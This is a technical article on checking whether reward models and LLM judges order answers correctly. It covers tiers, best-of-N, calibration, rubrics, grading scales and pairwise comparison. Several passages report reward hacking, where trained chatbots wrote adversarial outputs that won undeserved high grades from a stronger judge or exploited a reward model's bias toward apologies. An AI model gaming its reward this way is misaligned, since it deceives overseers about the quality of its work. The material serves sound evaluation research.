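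In practice the constants aren't completely arbitrary, because one network scores every prompt and tends to treat similar prompts alike. How far this helps depends on the training data. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), if people compared poems only with poems and programs only with programs, the data give no basis for comparing a poem's score with a program's. This may be why the reward models that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested were only partly right about differences between prompts.

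### Turn scores into tiers

Ranking the answers within each prompt removes the unknown constant. The whole procedure has four steps:

1. Collect many answers to each prompt and score them all.
2. Rank the answers to each prompt by score.
3. Cut every ranking at the same places, for example into quarters. Each band is a tier.
4. Record an independent outcome for each answer, average it by tier over the prompts, and test the adjacent spreads by resampling whole prompts.

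Equal bands are a reasonable start, but they can hide ordering errors among the highest scores. Many companies use reward models for best-of-N selection, where a model generates N answers and the one with the highest score is kept. The chance that the kept answer comes from between fractions a and b of the ranking, counted from the bottom, is bᴺ − aᴺ. With N = 64, it comes from the top 1% of answers 47% of the time.

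Suppose the pass rate rises with the score everywhere except in the top 1%.

| Tier, by rank within the prompt | Pass rate | Share of winners, N = 4 | N = 16 | N = 64 | N = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom 50% | 40% | 6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% to 90% | 60% | 59% | 19% | 0% | 0% |
| 90% to 99% | 70% | 30% | 67% | 52% | 8% |
| Top 1% | 50% | 4% | 15% | 47% | 92% |
| Pass rate of the winners | | 61.4% | 65.2% | 60.5% | 51.5% |

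The fault affects only one answer in a hundred, but it makes choosing from 256 answers by score hardly better than taking a random answer, which passes 50.8% of the time. Dividing the scores into quarters would have hidden the fault completely.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, plot the outcome against the within-prompt rank, which amounts to an outcome profile with very narrow tiers. They prove that best-of-N can get worse as N grows only if this curve turns down somewhere. They also warn against extrapolating. With 32 answers per prompt, the narrowest tier is the top 3%, and the data can't show what happens when N is above 32.

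Their results for real reward models are fairly reassuring. They tested 65 combinations of task and reward model, with 32 answers per prompt. Failures at the top were rare and all occurred in code generation. In a second test, four reward models scored 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems. None showed a clear downturn when they were given both the question and the answer. When one of them was given only the answer, the share of correct winners peaked at N = 4 and fell by about six percentage points by N = 256. The fall disappeared when the input kept its usual format with the question masked, so the unfamiliar format may have caused it.

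A downturn can occur even when correct answers score higher on average. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) reports scores for 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more.

Suppose half the answers are correct, and the scores of correct and wrong answers follow bell curves, with mean 1 and SD 1 for correct answers and mean 0 and SD 2 for wrong ones. A correct answer then outscores a wrong one 67% of the time. Among answers scoring between 1 and 2, 69% are correct, but among those scoring above 4, only 6% are. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a real example in which a long solution with many mathematical steps scored higher than 99.8% of all answers but was wrong.

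### Accuracy and the size of the score gap

The companion check uses pairs of answers in which one is known to be better. Testers group the pairs by the gap between their two scores and compute how often the better answer has the higher score in each group. This accuracy should rise with the gap. For a Bradley–Terry model, the formula predicts an accuracy of 57% for a gap of 0.3, 73% for a gap of 1 and 88% for a gap of 2.

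*WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) ran this check on a reward model trained without pairs. A language model sorted users' reactions in real chatbot conversations into levels of satisfaction from 1 (explicit rejection) to 4 (explicit satisfaction), and the reward model was trained on 186,000 examples to predict the level. On a public benchmark, its accuracy rose steadily with the gap between the two responses' scores. About half the pairs had a gap above 0.2, and the model was right on 87% of those. The two versions of the model were right on 77.0% and 78.4% of all pairs, which implies an accuracy of only 67% to 70% on the closer half.

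Peng and colleagues also measured calibration, meaning how well stated probabilities match actual frequencies. They used half the pairs to fit a curve that converts gaps into probabilities. On the other half, these probabilities were off by 2.76 percentage points on average, compared with 8.81 for ArmoRM, another reward model. This shows that the gaps carry information about confidence, but not that the raw gaps follow the Bradley–Terry formula, since the probabilities came from a fitted curve.

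Peng and colleagues separately tested comparisons between prompts. On 948 conversations that their model had not seen, they checked how often an answer that pleased its user scored higher than an answer to a different prompt that displeased its user. Their model clearly beat several models trained on pairs, as one would expect, since a satisfaction level has the same meaning for every prompt. But the test labels came from nearly the same procedure as their model's training labels, which gave it an advantage.

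Benchmarks of this kind usually leave out pairs of equally good answers. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a reward model can give such answers very different scores. When the prompt asked for a winner at Wimbledon 2019, Skywork V1 scored Novak Djokovic at −1.3 and Robert Farah at −19.3, though both are correct. It scored Jack Sock, a wrong answer, at −18.8. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap of 18 between the correct answers means that people would almost certainly prefer Djokovic to Farah. A good test set should therefore include some ties, for which the gap should be close to zero.

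*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (early 2026) presents another reward model, with a fixed scale from 1 to 9. The researchers considered single ratings too noisy for measuring calibration, so they grouped 1–3 as bad, 4–6 as normal and 7–9 as good. The calibration error was 26.7% for a general-purpose model, 10.6% for the same kind of model trained on pairs to use the scale, and 5.2% for a version that also learned from quality labels. Those labels had the same three levels as the test, so the last result is partly due to training on what the test measures. The three groups also don't show whether an answer rated 8 is better than one rated 7.

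Process reward models, which grade the steps of a solution, are easier to check because their scores refer to something observable. A score of 0.7 after the third step means a 70% chance of reaching the right answer from there. In *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had a solver complete each partial solution 16 times and compared the share that reached the right answer with the score. On four benchmarks of problems that include images, a standard process reward model had an average calibration error of 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their method reduced this to 0.19.

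Scores were too high when the solver completing the solutions was weaker than the one that had produced the training labels. This is a problem for anyone who stops work on a solution once its score falls below 0.5. If every score were too high by the same amount, the order wouldn't change, but with a weak solver the scores could easily be further off on hard problems than on easy ones. Qiao and colleagues report only the size of the errors. Grouping the partial solutions by score and averaging the success rates in each group would show whether the order holds. Sixteen completions give only a rough estimate of the success rate for one partial solution, with a standard error of up to 12.5 percentage points, but the noise mostly averages out over a large group.

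### Why calibrated pairs don't guarantee ordered tiers

A reward model can have well-calibrated probabilities for pairs and still rank the best answers in the wrong order. Suppose 1,000 pairs have a score gap of 1, for which the formula predicts 73% accuracy. The model is right on 76% of the 900 pairs of ordinary answers, but on only 46% of the 100 pairs where both answers are excellent. Its overall accuracy is exactly 73%, so it looks perfectly calibrated, even though the worse answer gets the higher score in 54% of the excellent pairs.

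A model can also become badly underconfident while its order stays intact. Dividing every score by ten leaves all the tiers unchanged, but a gap of 2 becomes 0.2, and the predicted probability drops from 88% to 55%.

A model can give the correct probability for every pair of items and still give the wrong probabilities for whole rankings. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three items whose six possible orders are equally likely. A model gives a probability of 1/3 to the order 1-2-3, 1/3 to the order 3-2-1, and 1/12 to each of the other four. Under this model, each item beats each other item half the time, which is correct, but the probabilities of all six orders are wrong.

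Thies and colleagues also compared calibration with accuracy for reward models on RewardBench 2, a benchmark where the task is to find the best of four answers. More accurate models tended to be better calibrated, but the correlation was weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions.

### Why errors at the top do the most harm

Zhang and colleagues base their warning about errors at the top, where training puts the most weight, on calculations with a reward that reverses part of the scale. The true quality of the starting model's answers is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the reward equals the true quality except in the reversed part. If the best half is reversed, for example, an answer of quality 1.0 gets a reward of 0.5 and an answer just above 0.5 gets almost 1.0.

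The win rate is how often an answer from the trained model beats a random answer from the starting model. Their formula gives these win rates when half the scale is reversed:

| β (smaller means more optimization) | Correct order | Worst half reversed | Best half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 57% | 56% |
| 0.3 | 74% | 72% | 63% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 90% | 60% |
| 0.02 | 98% | 98% | 52% |

At β = 1 the three rewards are hard to tell apart. With more optimization, errors among the worst answers stop mattering, because the trained model no longer produces such answers. When the errors are among the best answers, the win rate rises at first and then falls back toward 50%. The trained model moves equally far from its starting point in all three columns, so you can't tell from this distance which reward is faulty.

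The damage depends on how much of the scale is reversed. If only the top tenth is reversed, even unlimited optimization leads to answers at the 90th percentile of the original quality, a loss of at most ten percentile points. Real reward models can do worse than this simulation suggests, because they sometimes give top scores to very bad answers.

Zhang and colleagues address this by writing rubrics that separate excellent answers from good ones. GPT-4.1 first writes a rubric from the prompt alone. It then receives the two candidate answers that score highest on that rubric and adds criteria that distinguish them. For one medical prompt, two strong answers tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion about the need for urgent imaging, which only one met. Repeating the comparison focuses the rubric on differences among the highest-scoring answers.

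They used such rubrics to train an 8-billion-parameter model and compared its answers with those of a stronger version of the same model.

| Rubric, health prompts | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 21.7% |
| Refined with one pair of good answers | 22.4% |
| Refined with one pair of great answers | 26.5% |
| Refined with four pairs of great answers | 31.4% |
| Refined with four pairs of great and diverse answers | 34.4% |

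With the simpler rubrics, win rates peaked early and then fell sharply in long training runs. With the last kind, the fall came much later. The refined rubrics also agreed more often with GPT-4.1's preferences among strong answers. Agreement rose from 40.3% with the first rubric to 49.2% with four great pairs, while among weak answers it rose only from 66.2% to 68.9%. (Ties count as errors, so 40.3% isn't necessarily worse than guessing.)

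These figures support the theory only in part. The diverse pairs gave the best training results but slightly lower agreement among strong answers, 47.9%, so something besides accuracy on strong answers must have helped. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and decided the win rates, so the rubrics and win rates could share the same mistakes. Scores also rose from 0.300 to 0.351 on a separate health benchmark with criteria written by experts, which eases this concern somewhat.

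### When a stronger judge grades the results

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges that agree well with a stronger judge before training are also good to train on. They used gpt-oss-120b as the stronger judge and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its grades from 0 to 9. Some of these judges wrote out their reasoning before grading and some didn't. After this training, the two kinds differed much less in their agreement with gpt-oss-120b.

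The judges then supplied the rewards for training chatbots, and gpt-oss-120b graded the results. With the judges that didn't reason, the training reward kept rising while the grades from gpt-oss-120b began to fall. With the reasoning judges, both the reward and the grades became very high. The agreement measured beforehand did not predict such a large difference.

But the chatbots trained with reasoning judges had learned to write adversarial outputs that also earned undeserved high grades from gpt-oss-120b. One of them, based on the small model Llama 3.1 8B, won about 90% of creative writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash on a public benchmark judged by GPT-4.1. High grades from a second model therefore can't show that a reward has worked, although a second model's grades can reveal that it has failed, as they did for the judges that didn't reason.

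### How training can undo the order

An outcome profile measured before training describes only the answers the model gives before training. Suppose one answer in 1,000 has a flaw that the reward model scores highly, so that it gets 1.0 while all the others get 0.5. A test with 2,000 answers would contain about two of these, too few to affect any tier. At β = 0.1, training multiplies their odds by exp(0.5/0.1), or 148, so they make up 13% of the new answers. At β = 0.05, they make up 96%.

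The top tier then consists almost entirely of answers that were practically absent from the original test. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a real case in which a reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The chatbot in training exploited this, and the training collapsed.

Higher reward scores can stop corresponding to better answers early in training. *Better Call Reward* (2026) tracks a model being trained to answer legal questions. Across steps 15, 30 and 45 of 476, the average reward rose (−0.350, −0.342, −0.088) while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell (50%, 44%, 33%). Over the whole run, the correlation between reward and correctness stayed near zero. The finished model was 43 percentage points less accurate than the original on 320 other questions, and its answers were longer, with more citations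 and legal jargon.

The outcome test therefore has to be repeated during training, with new answers and new outcomes at each checkpoint. Sampling the highest-scored answers heavily is useful because training will produce more answers like them. In the legal example, fewer than a hundred questions with known answers were enough to show that something was going badly wrong.

Training can also exploit score differences between equally good answers, like the two Wimbledon champions. Viswanathan and colleagues try to prevent this by scoring each answer several times with random parts of the network switched off. They use the variation in scores to sort answers into groups, and give every answer in a group the same reward. In training on mathematics and instruction-following, this was never significantly worse than using the raw scores and was often much better. Some ties in a reward are therefore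 useful, provided the answers are equally good.

### Rubrics that add up yes-or-no criteria

A reward based on a list of yes-or-no criteria also claims an order. If each criterion has the same weight, an answer that meets five of them should get a higher reward than one that meets four. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, tested whether it does when the judge gives each criterion a continuous score, based on how probable it finds "yes" compared with "no". They describe the score as

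score on a criterion = baseline + gain × (1 if the answer meets it, 0 if not) + noise.

A criterion's gain is the average difference in score between answers that meet it and answers that don't. It is large for criteria on which the judge is confident. With the small model Mistral-7B as the judge, the gains in one dataset averaged 22, with an SD of about 9. Suppose three equally weighted criteria have gains of 12, 12 and 31. Meeting the first two adds 24 points to an answer's score and meeting only the third adds 31, so the worse answer scores higher.

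Fan and colleagues measured how often the rewards ranked answers correctly, by the number of criteria each one met. In one test, each prompt had 16 criteria and six answers.

| Judge and method | Pairs in the right order | All six answers in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, sum of scores | 86.3% | 14.9% |
| Mistral-7B, count of yes verdicts | 73.8% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, sum of scores | 93.4% | 37.0% |
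| Qwen3.6-27B, count of yes verdicts | 88.7% | 17.2% |

The difference between the two columns is about what one should expect, because a reward model can order most pairs correctly and still almost never get a whole ranking right. Six answers form up to 15 pairs, and one reversed pair makes the whole ranking wrong. If each pair independently had an 86.3% chance of being right, all 15 would be right 11% of the time.

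Counting yes verdicts gives every criterion the same influence, but it produces many ties, which count as errors here. Rescaling the scores so that every criterion has the same gain doesn't help either. Even when the calculation used the true labels, rescaling lowered Mistral's share of fully correct rankings from 14.9% to 12.4%. Dividing a criterion's scores by a small gain also magnifies their noise.

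Fan and colleagues found that limiting extreme scores works better. They split the scores for a prompt's answers into a low and a high cluster, take the median of each, and move any score outside these two medians to the nearer one. No single criterion can then outweigh several others by a huge margin. The share of fully correct rankings rose to 16.1% for Mistral and 42.1% for Qwen. The effect on training was larger. A model that scored 43.3 on a writing benchmark reached 45.8 after training with the plain sums and 52.2 with the limited scores, averaged over three runs.

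Giving important criteria more weight was less reliable. A criterion's real influence is its weight times its gain, so a heavily weighted criterion with a large gain can dominate the total. The benchmark's official weights lowered the share of fully correct rankings in four of ten settings and left it unchanged in two.

The correct order in this study is based on how many criteria each answer meets, and a model supplied the labels for the prompts with six answers. The results show how faithfully a reward reproduces the rubric, but an answer that meets twelve criteria could still be less useful than one that meets eleven. To test that, one could treat the number of criteria met as the grade and compare answers whose counts differ by one on an independent outcome, such as whether a program passes its hidden tests.

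## Change the scale or the way scores are read

A judge whose grades fail a test may still be usable. Two neighbouring grades may mean much the same thing, or the judge may detect a difference that a whole number can't express. Merging grades, changing the scale or reading the scores differently can help in these cases. If the judge can't detect the difference at all, it needs a better rubric or a replacement, because these changes can't supply the missing information.

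### Merge grades that do equally well

Two of the four steps in the example of the 2,000 programs failed their tests. The step from 1 to 2 had too few programs behind it, and the pass rate fell slightly from 4 to 5. Joining 1 with 2 and 4 with 5 leaves three tiers:

| Tier | Programs | Passes | Pass rate | Change from the tier below | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grades 1 and 2 | 200 | 74 | 37% | – | – |
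| Grade 3 | 300 | 165 | 55% | +18 points | 4.0 |
| Grades 4 and 5 | 1,500 | 918 | 61.2% | +6.2 points | 2.0 |

Both steps now exceed 1.645, so under the safe rule the three tiers pass where the five grades did not.

Merging grades 4 and 5 loses little information, since the data already rule out a large advantage for grade 5. Merging grades 1 and 2 is harder to defend, because it probably discards a real difference. A company that needs to tell bad programs from very bad ones should collect more examples of both instead.

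This result doesn't yet confirm the order, because we chose which grades to merge after seeing the pass rates. For example, suppose a judge's five grades all have the same true pass rate and contain the same number of items. Someone looking for a useful cutoff can split the grades in four places. Each split has a 5% chance of being significant by luck in a one-sided test, but the chance that at least one of the four is significant is about 14%.

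The remedy is to keep the three tiers unchanged and test them on new programs. If the true pass rates are the ones in the table, a test on 2,000 new programs would confirm the order a little over 60% of the time, and raising that to 80% would take about 3,200. These estimates are probably optimistic, since tiers chosen for their good results tend to do worse the next time.

If the reason for merging grades doesn't involve the outcomes, one can merge the grades first and then use all the outcomes for the test, without collecting new data. For example, repeat gradings might show that the same program often gets a 4 one time and a 5 the next, or disordered thresholds might show that the judge skips a grade.

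Merging can also hide a real fault. If programs graded 5 are actually worse than those graded 4, the merged tier has an acceptable average, but anyone who picks the programs graded 5 will still get the worse ones.

### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression merges grades by a fixed rule. It finds the non-decreasing profile closest to the observed one, giving larger tiers more weight. The procedure starts at the lowest tier and moves up. Whenever a tier has a lower mean than the tier below it, the procedure pools the two and gives both their joint mean. If that joint mean is lower than the mean of the next tier down, it pools that tier as well.

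For the programs, this pools only grades 4 and 5 and gives the same profile as in Wolak's test (30, 40, 55, 61.2 and 61.2). Grades 1 and 2 stay separate because the method pools grades only where the mean falls from one grade to the next, regardless of how uncertain the means are.

Isotonic regression never produces a profile that falls, so the fitted profile can't serve as evidence of order, and any test of order has to use the original means. Suppose a judge grades at random, and its five equal-sized tiers happen to have pass rates of 48%, 51%, 49%, 52% and 50%. Isotonic regression turns these into 48%, 50%, 50%, 51% and 51%, which makes the random grades look weakly ordered.

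Isotonic regression is good at correcting the level of the grades. It converts each grade into an expected outcome, so that a 4 or a 5 from this judge means a 61% chance of passing the hidden tests. This helps when a judge is too severe or too lenient and somebody needs to set a pass mark.

The conversion does almost nothing to improve the choice between answers to the same prompt. When Landesberg applied it to five judges, their overall correlations with the reference labels rose by about 23% on average, but the share of the possible gain they captured when picking the best of four answers fell by only 0.3 percentage points. We should expect this, because the conversion can make two scores equal but can't reverse their order.

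Landesberg also tried adding answer length to the conversion. This raised the captured gain by 2.6 points, because length broke many ties. But among pairs with a definite order, the share in the right order fell by 3.7 points.

### How many grades to offer

Language models seem to agree with human graders best on a short scale, although a longer one leaves more room for small differences. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), twelve graduate students and six language models scored the same 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The study measured agreement between the average human score and the average model score with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores are identical and falls if one set is higher or more spread out than the other. Agreement was 0.853 on the 0-to-5 scale, 0.805 on 0 to 10 and 0.840 on 0 to 100.

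These figures are weak evidence about the best number of grades, because all raters could give fractional scores on every scale. A rater on the 0-to-5 scale could give 3.7, so the experiment changed the range of the scores but didn't limit how many different scores were possible. The best scale also differed by task, with 0 to 10 best for chatbot answers to open-ended questions and 0 to 100 best for judging whether two sentences mean the same.

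The human raters may have caused part of the dip at 0 to 10. The six men agreed with each other less on that scale (0.836) than on 0 to 5 (0.904) or 0 to 100 (0.898), while the six women were about equally consistent on 0 to 5 and 0 to 10. The models' agreement with the men also fell much further at 0 to 10 than their agreement with the women. With so few raters, this pattern could easily be specific to these people.

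The range of numbers a judge is given can affect its scores even when the number of grades doesn't. *Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5-mini score its own answers on thirteen ranges, some deliberately odd, such as 0.74–1.48. The study converted every score to a 0–100 scale and compared it with the same answer's score on the 0–5 range. Across the other twelve ranges, 14.2% of scores differed by more than 10 points. The share was about 10% for familiar ranges, from 0–10 up to 0–1,000, and 24% for 0.74–1.48.

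The judge seems to overuse certain numbers. It gave 78.9% of answers the maximum on the 0-to-5 scale, but on a scale from 6.2 to 7.2 it gave 58.5% a 7.0, which looks close to the maximum but converts to only 80 out of 100. Telling the judge to give fully correct answers the maximum largely solved this for mathematics problems, reducing the share of scores that moved by more than 10 points from 64.8% to 3.2%. For open-ended questions, the share only fell from 97.1% to 71.6%, perhaps because few answers to such questions are clearly perfect.

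Changing the range mostly shifted the level of the scores. Kim and colleagues also ranked eight models by the average score of their answers, and the ranking stayed the same on all six ranges they tried. But the order of averages over hundreds of answers can stay the same even when the order of many single answers changes. They report how well each judge separates right answers from wrong ones, but only as one figure per judge, so we can't tell which range separates them best. The 0-to-5 scale did little to distinguish the top answers, since 78.9% of answers got the maximum score, which means at least 62% of pairs tied.

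Search results provide better evidence about the number of grades. In *Likert or Not*, Godfrey, Nie and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o grade each document's relevance to a query, using 2, 3, 5, 7 or 11 grades. They sorted the documents by grade and compared the ranking with existing relevance labels. They used NDCG@10, which is higher when the most relevant documents are near the top of the first ten and is 1 for a perfect ranking. The averages over their ten public collections are as follows.

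| Number of grades | Average NDCG@10 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.527 |
| 3 | 0.558 |
| 5 | 0.568 |
| 7 | 0.574 |
| 11 | 0.571 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the first few extra grades. Results on one collection, where the task is to find arguments on controversial questions, got steadily worse as grades were added, from 0.427 with two grades to 0.359 with eleven. Godfrey and colleagues suspect that their general-purpose prompt didn't suit that task.

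Using a scale with far more than ten grades appears to add nothing if one uses only the judge's most likely grade. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared scales of 9 and 99 grades on pairs of answers with a known winner. With the longer scale, GPT-4o's share of tied pairs rose from 17% to 20%, and its accuracy fell from 84.0% to 81.7%. For Llama 3.1 8B, ties fell from 35% to 24%, but accuracy stayed at about 72%.

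Landesberg's experiment had the same limit. Rounding the scores from 0 to 100 into 20 equal bins left the tie rate at 65% and the captured gain at 20.7%. GPT-5 had used only about 20 different values, so the rounding removed almost nothing. The result therefore doesn't show whether a scale would work better if the judge really used 100 values.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things. The comparison that favoured 0 to 5 measured whether people and models give the same numbers, which depends heavily on the overall level of their scores. The search study measured only order. Two or three grades are too few for that because they force ties between documents of different relevance. If a scale has more grades than the judge can tell apart, the extra ones go unused or add noise. The earlier comparison of 1 to 5 and 1 to 10 scales fits this,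 since ten grades helped Llama 70B but not InternLM.

A scale of about seven to eleven grades, with a description for each, is a sensible starting point for ranking. For a pass mark or for comparison with human grades, the scale the human graders use is better. Order is easier to confirm over fewer grades, so one can let the judge use eleven and decide beforehand to group them into four or five for the test.

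### Read more than the printed grade

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next word or number before it prints one. When a judge gives a grade, those probabilities show how close it was to giving a different grade.

Suppose a judge gives program A a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5, and gives program B a 90% chance of a 4 and a 10% chance of a 5. If the judge always prints the most likely grade, both programs get a 4 and tie. The probability-weighted average separates them:

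program A: 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 5 = 4.4

program B: 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 5 = 4.1

Averaging the possible grades, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each, can separate two answers that get the same printed grade but different probabilities. In Wang, Zhang and Choi's study, this weighted average was more accurate than the most likely grade in 92 of 120 combinations of judge, test set and prompt format. When the judges graded answers one at a time without writing an explanation, it raised accuracy on the main test set from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for Llama 3.1 8B.

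Nearly all of that gain came from breaking ties. GPT-4o's most likely grades tied on 17% of pairs, and on those pairs the weighted average favoured the better answer 72% of the time. Since a tie counts as half right, breaking the ties adds 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50), or 3.7 points, out of a total gain of 4.0. The same calculation for Llama gives 6.7 points out of 7.1.

An old objection to averaging grades is that the steps between them may be unequal. A program certain to get a 4 and a program with equal chances of a 3 and a 5 both average 4.0, but treating them as equal is justified only if the step from 3 to 4 is the same size as the step from 4 to 5. Wang and colleagues also tried a method that avoids this assumption. It calculates how often a grade drawn at random for one answer would be higher than a grade drawn for the other, which depends only on the order of the grades. Its accuracy was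 87.8% for GPT-4o and 78.9% for Llama, almost the same as with the weighted average, so assuming equal steps did little harm here.

The method works best if the judge gives its grade straight away. When GPT-4o wrote a short explanation first, the average spread of its probabilities fell by more than half, because the explanation committed it to one grade. For Llama, explaining first lowered the accuracy of the weighted average from 79.3% to 72.7%. All four judges in the study are from 2024 or earlier, so this may not hold for newer models that reason at length. Some companies also don't let users see the probabilities that the method needs.

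*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) combines probability weighting with a longer scale. The judge scores each answer on a 100-point scale, and the method averages the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, and converts the result back to the original 5-point scale. For Llama 3.1 70B, the rate at which scores conflicted with the same judge's direct comparisons fell from 23.32% to 14.89%. Weighting the probabilities on the original 5-point scale lowered it to 17.08%, so most of the improvement didn't require the longer scale. For GPT-4o, the improvement was smaller, and weighting alone accounted for less than half of it.

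Fewer conflicts don't necessarily mean better grades. A tied score counts as a conflict whenever the direct comparison finds a winner, so breaking these ties with a coin toss would remove half of the conflicts they cause without adding any information. The scores could also become more consistent with comparisons that are wrong. The results were less impressive against reference scores checked by people. On the 5-point scale, the new scores were closer to the reference than the old ones in 45% to 57% of cases, depending on the judge.

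Training results give some further evidence that the scores improved. Two small models trained on preferences derived from the new scores won 24.2% and 18.8% of comparisons against a benchmark's standard answers, compared with 20.9% and 15.1% when the preferences came from ordinary 5-point scores. GPT-4o decided the winners, so this isn't an independent measure either.

To get finer scores, Girrbach and colleagues asked judges whether an answer was good and used the probability of "yes" as the score. They also trained small classifiers, or probes, to predict quality from a judge's internal activity just before it graded. Weighted averages and "yes" probabilities raised average accuracy on pairs by up to 5 percentage points over printed grades from 1 to 10 with ties broken at random.

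Which method works depends on the judge and the purpose. The "yes" probabilities bunched near 0 and 1, so they matched human ratings on a 5-point scale poorly. Weighted averages were among the best methods for that task. Prometheus, a model trained specifically as a judge, couldn't follow the new prompts at all. Probes still recovered useful scores from it, but training a probe requires labelled answers and access to the model's internals.

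### Average several gradings

When the probabilities aren't available, averaging several grades of the same answer estimates the same weighted average. For programs A and B above, averaging eight grades for each cuts the chance of a tie from 58% to 8%.

Lail (2026), in *An Empirical Investigation of Practical LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques on RewardBench 2*, tested averaging repeated gradings with GPT-5.4 as the judge. For each of 1,753 prompts, the judge graded four answers from 1 to 10 and had to give the best answer the highest score. With one grading per answer, it succeeded on 71.7% of prompts. Averaging eight gradings raised the success rate by 9.8 percentage points and reduced the number of ties from 353 to 77.

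This test counted ties as failures, which exaggerates the benefit of averaging. If every tie were between the correct answer and one other, breaking ties at random would have added about 10 points to the result for single gradings and about 2 to the result for averages, leaving averaging only about 2 points ahead. The real gain is probably between 2 and 9.8 points, since some ties would have involved more answers or left out the correct one.

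Eight gradings cost only about five times as much as one, because the judge reads the answer only once. The cheaper GPT-5.4 mini reached 79.2% with eight gradings, for 1.2 times the cost of a single grading by the full model. Lail works for a company that sells evaluation tools, but the technique requires no special product. Adding one sentence to the prompt about what matters for the type of task, such as valid reasoning in mathematics, gained 3 points on its own at almost no cost.

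Removing ties may improve choices only slightly. In a test on 500 prompts, Landesberg found that averaging five gradings cut the share of prompts with a tie for first place from 99% to 29%, but raised accuracy only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Regrading only the top two answers, and only when there was no clear winner, reached 51.0% accuracy with an average of 7.7 gradings per prompt instead of 20.

### Ask for direct comparisons

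One way to choose between two answers is to show the judge both and ask which is better. Landesberg tested this on 7,000 pairs of answers, using GPT-5 both to grade answers and to compare them. When comparing, GPT-5 could also call a tie.

| | Separate scores, 0 to 100 | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs tied | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Accuracy on the pairs it ordered | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Tie-aware accuracy | 60.5% | 80.6% |
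| Share of the possible gain captured | 21.1% | 61.2% |

The judge could evidently detect differences in quality that its scores didn't show. In 3,662 pairs, the scores tied although the reference labels favoured one answer. When the judge compared those answers directly, it chose a winner 97.9% of the time and was right on 78.5%. Its accuracy over all pairs rose with the gap between the labels, from 66.3% for small gaps to 94.1% for large ones.

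The pairs included 500 in which one answer was deliberately unhelpful. Leaving these out would lower the tie-aware accuracy of direct comparisons by only about two points. It could lower the captured gain by more, because choosing the better answer in each of these pairs gains so much. The easy pairs helped both formats, so they don't explain the difference between the two columns. The doubts about who or what produced the reference labels also apply here.

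With four candidates, the results are mixed. On 3,741 prompts with some comparisons available, combining those comparisons raised the captured gain from 20.7% to 51.3% and the share of prompts where the judge found the best answer from 31.8% to 40.8%. But hardly any of these prompts had all six pairwise comparisons.

In two smaller tests, Landesberg ran all six comparisons, and they did worse than separate scores. With GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts, the comparisons captured 12.3% of the gain and separate scores captured 26.2%. With GPT-5 on 40 prompts, the figures were 68.6% and 79.8%. The comparisons also used more than twice as many tokens. These samples are small, and the 79.8% is so far from the 21.0% on the main set of 5,000 prompts that the experiments may not be comparable. They still show that a method that works with two candidates may not work with four.

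One reason may be that comparisons can contradict each other. A judge might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which leaves no best answer. *TrustJudge* had judges compare each pair in both orders and recorded a tie if the two verdicts differed. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, 7.2% of groups of four answers and 15.2% of groups of five contained a contradiction.

Averaging the probabilities from both orders before choosing a winner reduces contradictions. Suppose the judge gives A a 70% chance of being better when A comes first, but only 45% when B comes first. The two verdicts disagree, but the average of 57.5% still favours A. This method cut the share of groups of five with a contradiction from 15.2% to 4.4%. Wang, Zhang and Choi also tested it against known winners. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 56.7% to 73.1% when they combined the probabilities instead of the verdicts.

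Comparisons seem to work better for stronger judges. In the same study, GPT-4o's best result was 90.5% with comparisons and 88.0% with separate scores. Llama 3.1 8B did better with separate scores, at 79.3% against 74.2% with comparisons.

A judge can also sort a whole list at once. Godfrey and colleagues compared this with grading each result on its own from 0 to 10, using four models and ten public collections of search results. Sorting was significantly better in only 9 of the 40 combinations of model and collection. On two private collections of tax documents, which the models are unlikely to have seen in training, sorting was better in nearly every case, though mostly by a small margin. Sorting used about 3.4 times as many tokens.

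Direct comparisons, however accurate, don't show how good either item is in absolute terms. The winner may be excellent or merely less bad than the loser, so comparisons alone can't support a pass mark. Asking for both a ranking and scores doesn't reliably solve this. When Godfrey and colleagues did so, the scores separated relevant from irrelevant documents better in 10 of the 40 combinations, but worse in 15 or 17, depending on the measure.

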